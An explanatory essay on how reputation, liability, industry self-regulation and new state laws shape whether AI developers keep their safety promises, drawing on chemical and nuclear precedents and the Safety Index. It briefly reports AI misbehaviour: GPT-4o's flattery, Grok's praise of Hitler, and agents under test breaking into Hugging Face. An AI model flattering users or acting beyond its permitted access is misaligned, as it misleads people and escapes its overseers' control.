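Damage to a company's reputation is greatest in the first weeks after a failure. Customers can keep up the pressure for longer, but only over faults they can see. A programmer notices when a classifier blocks harmless code, but nobody can tell from an ordinary conversation whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised.

Employees can often tell whether a company is keeping its promises, and some will still care a year later, but they have to be free to speak. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the person who signed it from criticising the company.

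Competition can make safety work unprofitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of extra testing costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%. If the failure would cost the company $500 million, the testing saves $25 million on average and is worth doing. But if a rival could use that month to take customers worth $30 million, the total cost of testing rises to $50 million, and a company that cares only about money will skip it.

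A rule that made both companies wait would remove the $30 million loss. Liability could also change the decision. If courts made the company pay for harm to other people, raising the cost of a failure to $1.2 billion, testing would save $60 million and be worth doing even if the rival didn't wait. Fading attention makes testing less worthwhile because it shrinks the part of the $500 million that comes from bad publicity.

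Competition can lead AI developers to back away from their pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and some cited what competitors might do. But OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in autumn 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

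Rivals can also push each other towards caution. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start and that OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage them from keeping good records. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. That is easier if the company had an internal report describing the danger and didn't act on it. In 2024, legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that this could deter developers from documenting the risks of their models.

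Ignorance is not a complete defence, since a court can also ask what a careful company would have known. A legal duty to record and report serious incidents would further weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because failing to keep a record would itself break the law.

Government pressure can have more effect than fear of a lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such pressure is why Anthropic allows more openness about cybersecurity jailbreaks than about biological ones, since the company opened the cybersecurity channel after the US order against Fable 5. The greater danger of biological weapons may be another reason.

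### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, and researchers have had decades to examine the results.

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The US industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not say by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and by the time of the best-known study of the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements.

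In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

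The slower improvement is uncertain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen impressive progress and might have credited the programme. An AI company that reports fewer failures after joining a voluntary scheme could mislead people in the same way.

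Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that taking part prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The program may have done better on accidents than on emissions because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, chatbot developers may work harder to prevent embarrassing answers than emotional dependence, which users may pay for.

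From 2005, the programme required members to get certified by a third party, but this did not obviously help. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents, and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found none on emissions. Certification may have had an effect too small to detect, but these results are a reason to doubt that audits alone will make AI companies keep their promises.

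#### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies and describes a much more demanding system than Responsible Care.

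INPO inspects every site every two years. A team of about 20 people, including staff from other companies' plants, spends two weeks there and several more on preparation and review. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5, and its president reads out every grade to the chief executives of all the companies in a private meeting. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown. The industry's insurer also sees the grades and charges well-rated plants less.

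INPO also tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, about serious problems. In the 1980s, INPO inspectors found safety problems throughout the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns led the regulator to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

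Rees's 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than 100 interviews, credits INPO with a large part of the industry's improvement in safety. Emergency reactor shutdowns have become much less common since the 1980s. But every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and nobody can cleanly separate its effect from the regulator's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

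People also disagree about why INPO worked. King and Lenox emphasise the regulator, which could punish companies that ignored the institute. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) instead credits chief executives' involvement and harsh but private reviews by peers. Both explanations could be right, since executives probably take a bad grade more seriously when a shutdown could follow.

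| | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Institute staff and experts from other companies |
| What they check | Whether the company follows the practices | How the plant performs |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | All the chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator |
| Cost of doing badly | Gentle pressure | Higher premiums, lost jobs, possible shutdown |

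Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which is a helpful similarity to the nuclear industry. But these companies compete fiercely, whereas government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities. A utility could spend a month repairing a plant without falling behind a rival. AI developers also have more secrets to protect, which makes it harder to let a competitor's engineers inspect their work.

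### Have AI companies kept their commitments?

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to red-team their models and offer bounties for flaws. Apple joined in July 2024. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies complied.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

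The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for bounties and similar rewards for outsiders was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming had covered all the risks named in the commitment.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies had promised public reports for only one of the eight commitments, and some have good reasons to keep details of their security secret. In other respects, the scoring was generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, partly because those whose models produced neither got the points automatically. The researchers also had no scores from before 2023, so they couldn't show whether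 the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

When a promise is vague, a company and its critics can disagree about whether it was broken. In August 2025, British lawmakers called Google's delay in publishing a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro a "failure to honour" the pledge it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

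#### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than formal pledges and comes out about twice a year, so it can show change over time. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

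The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives the scores from the previous winter for comparison.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
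| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's grade fell because its score dropped by just 0.03 points. Differences that small mean little, particularly since the summer edition added a reviewer and two indicators, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

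Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also a risk. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework. Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

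Other companies responded to an earlier edition without disputing particular scores. OpenAI said it shares its safety frameworks and evaluations to help raise industry standards, and Google DeepMind said its work on safety would keep pace with its models' abilities. xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The American Bazaar.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, so a company with well-written policies may outscore one with more careful engineering. Its influence is also uneven. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and five of the nine companies answered it. But for the first time since the index began, xAI, whose score fell sharply, didn't answer.

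### Pressure over children and teenagers

Lawsuits have probably done more to change how chatbots treat minors than any report card. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week later and introduced them in September. In November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

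The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the companies, though the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, had also begun an inquiry into companion chatbots that September. Character.AI made the more drastic change by removing the feature that had caused the concern. OpenAI's controls depended on parents setting them up and on the system detecting danger.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The company said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). It also promised to notify parents about dangerous conversations and to make the chatbot behave less like a friend. Automatic enrolment reaches teenagers whose parents would never open the settings, but only if OpenAI can identify those teenagers, and its age checks had previously missed many minors.

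For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some worked less well than before. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no alert arrived. The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version. Chatterjee (2026) also reports in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that the chatbot still talked to teenagers like a friend.

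The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. Its prompts don't show how often real teenagers run into these problems, but the missing alerts are hard to dismiss. If alerts had worked even a quarter of the time, the chance of getting none from 12 independent accounts would have been about 3%. OpenAI's system may behave differently on accounts with a longer history. The company could show this by publishing how often it alerts parents and how often it misses a case.

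Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, according to Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). Lawsuits deter a bankrupt company much less, because it can't pay full damages and has little reputation left to protect. A buyer of the product could also drop the restrictions on minors, unless a court or a law required it to keep them.

### When promises become duties

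Several US states have begun to require what the leading developers used to do voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Starting on 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

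These laws should make it harder for companies to forget a promise, because the duty to report continues after the news coverage stops. But the penalties are modest. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers. The laws also focus on catastrophic risks, so they probably would not have required a report about GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's praise of Hitler.

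The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. According to Reuters, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

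The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by setting dates, so outsiders can at least check whether each company has hired an auditor. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The commitments are also the same for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, as for companies that run chatbots for hundreds of millions of people. Wang and colleagues recommended tailoring commitments to each company's role and having companies publish what they did to meet them.

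Courts may set their own standard. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the case reaches a judgment, it could help define what reasonable care means for a developer testing a dangerous model. OpenAI has published a good deal about its failures that year, and if those accounts help the state win, companies could become more guarded about disclosing theirs.

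### Does law preserve weak practice or make good practice last?

Critics of early regulation worry that it will make today's methods a permanent standard. A law that named particular jailbreak tests, for example, would soon be out of date, because models learn to pass tests made from past failures. Companies that already did more than the law required might also cut back to the minimum.

Laws can encourage vague promises. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so promising to stop at a specific threshold carries a legal risk that a looser promise avoids. The Safety Index found that developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some of these lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Many earlier frameworks had the same gaps, so the laws may not have caused them.

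The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling argues that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it, and cites two cases in which regulators stepped back. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". In the other case, American power companies offered a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator held off making rules. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

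Law also prevents companies within its reach from gaining an advantage over rivals by skipping safeguards and shipping first. No voluntary pledge can do this, because any company can leave when waiting becomes expensive.

A law can avoid much of the freezing problem by requiring results and records while leaving the methods open. For instance, it could require developers to measure and report each year how often parental alerts fail, without prescribing how the alerts work. Regulators would still have to revise the required measurements as new failures appeared. King, a researcher who studied Responsible Care, reached a similar view of private programmes. The more effective ones have an outside threat, impartial checks and a regular way to change their own rules, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Nuclear operators had all three.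 Their regulator could close a plant, and their institute kept raising its standards and discouraged inspectors from merely ticking boxes.
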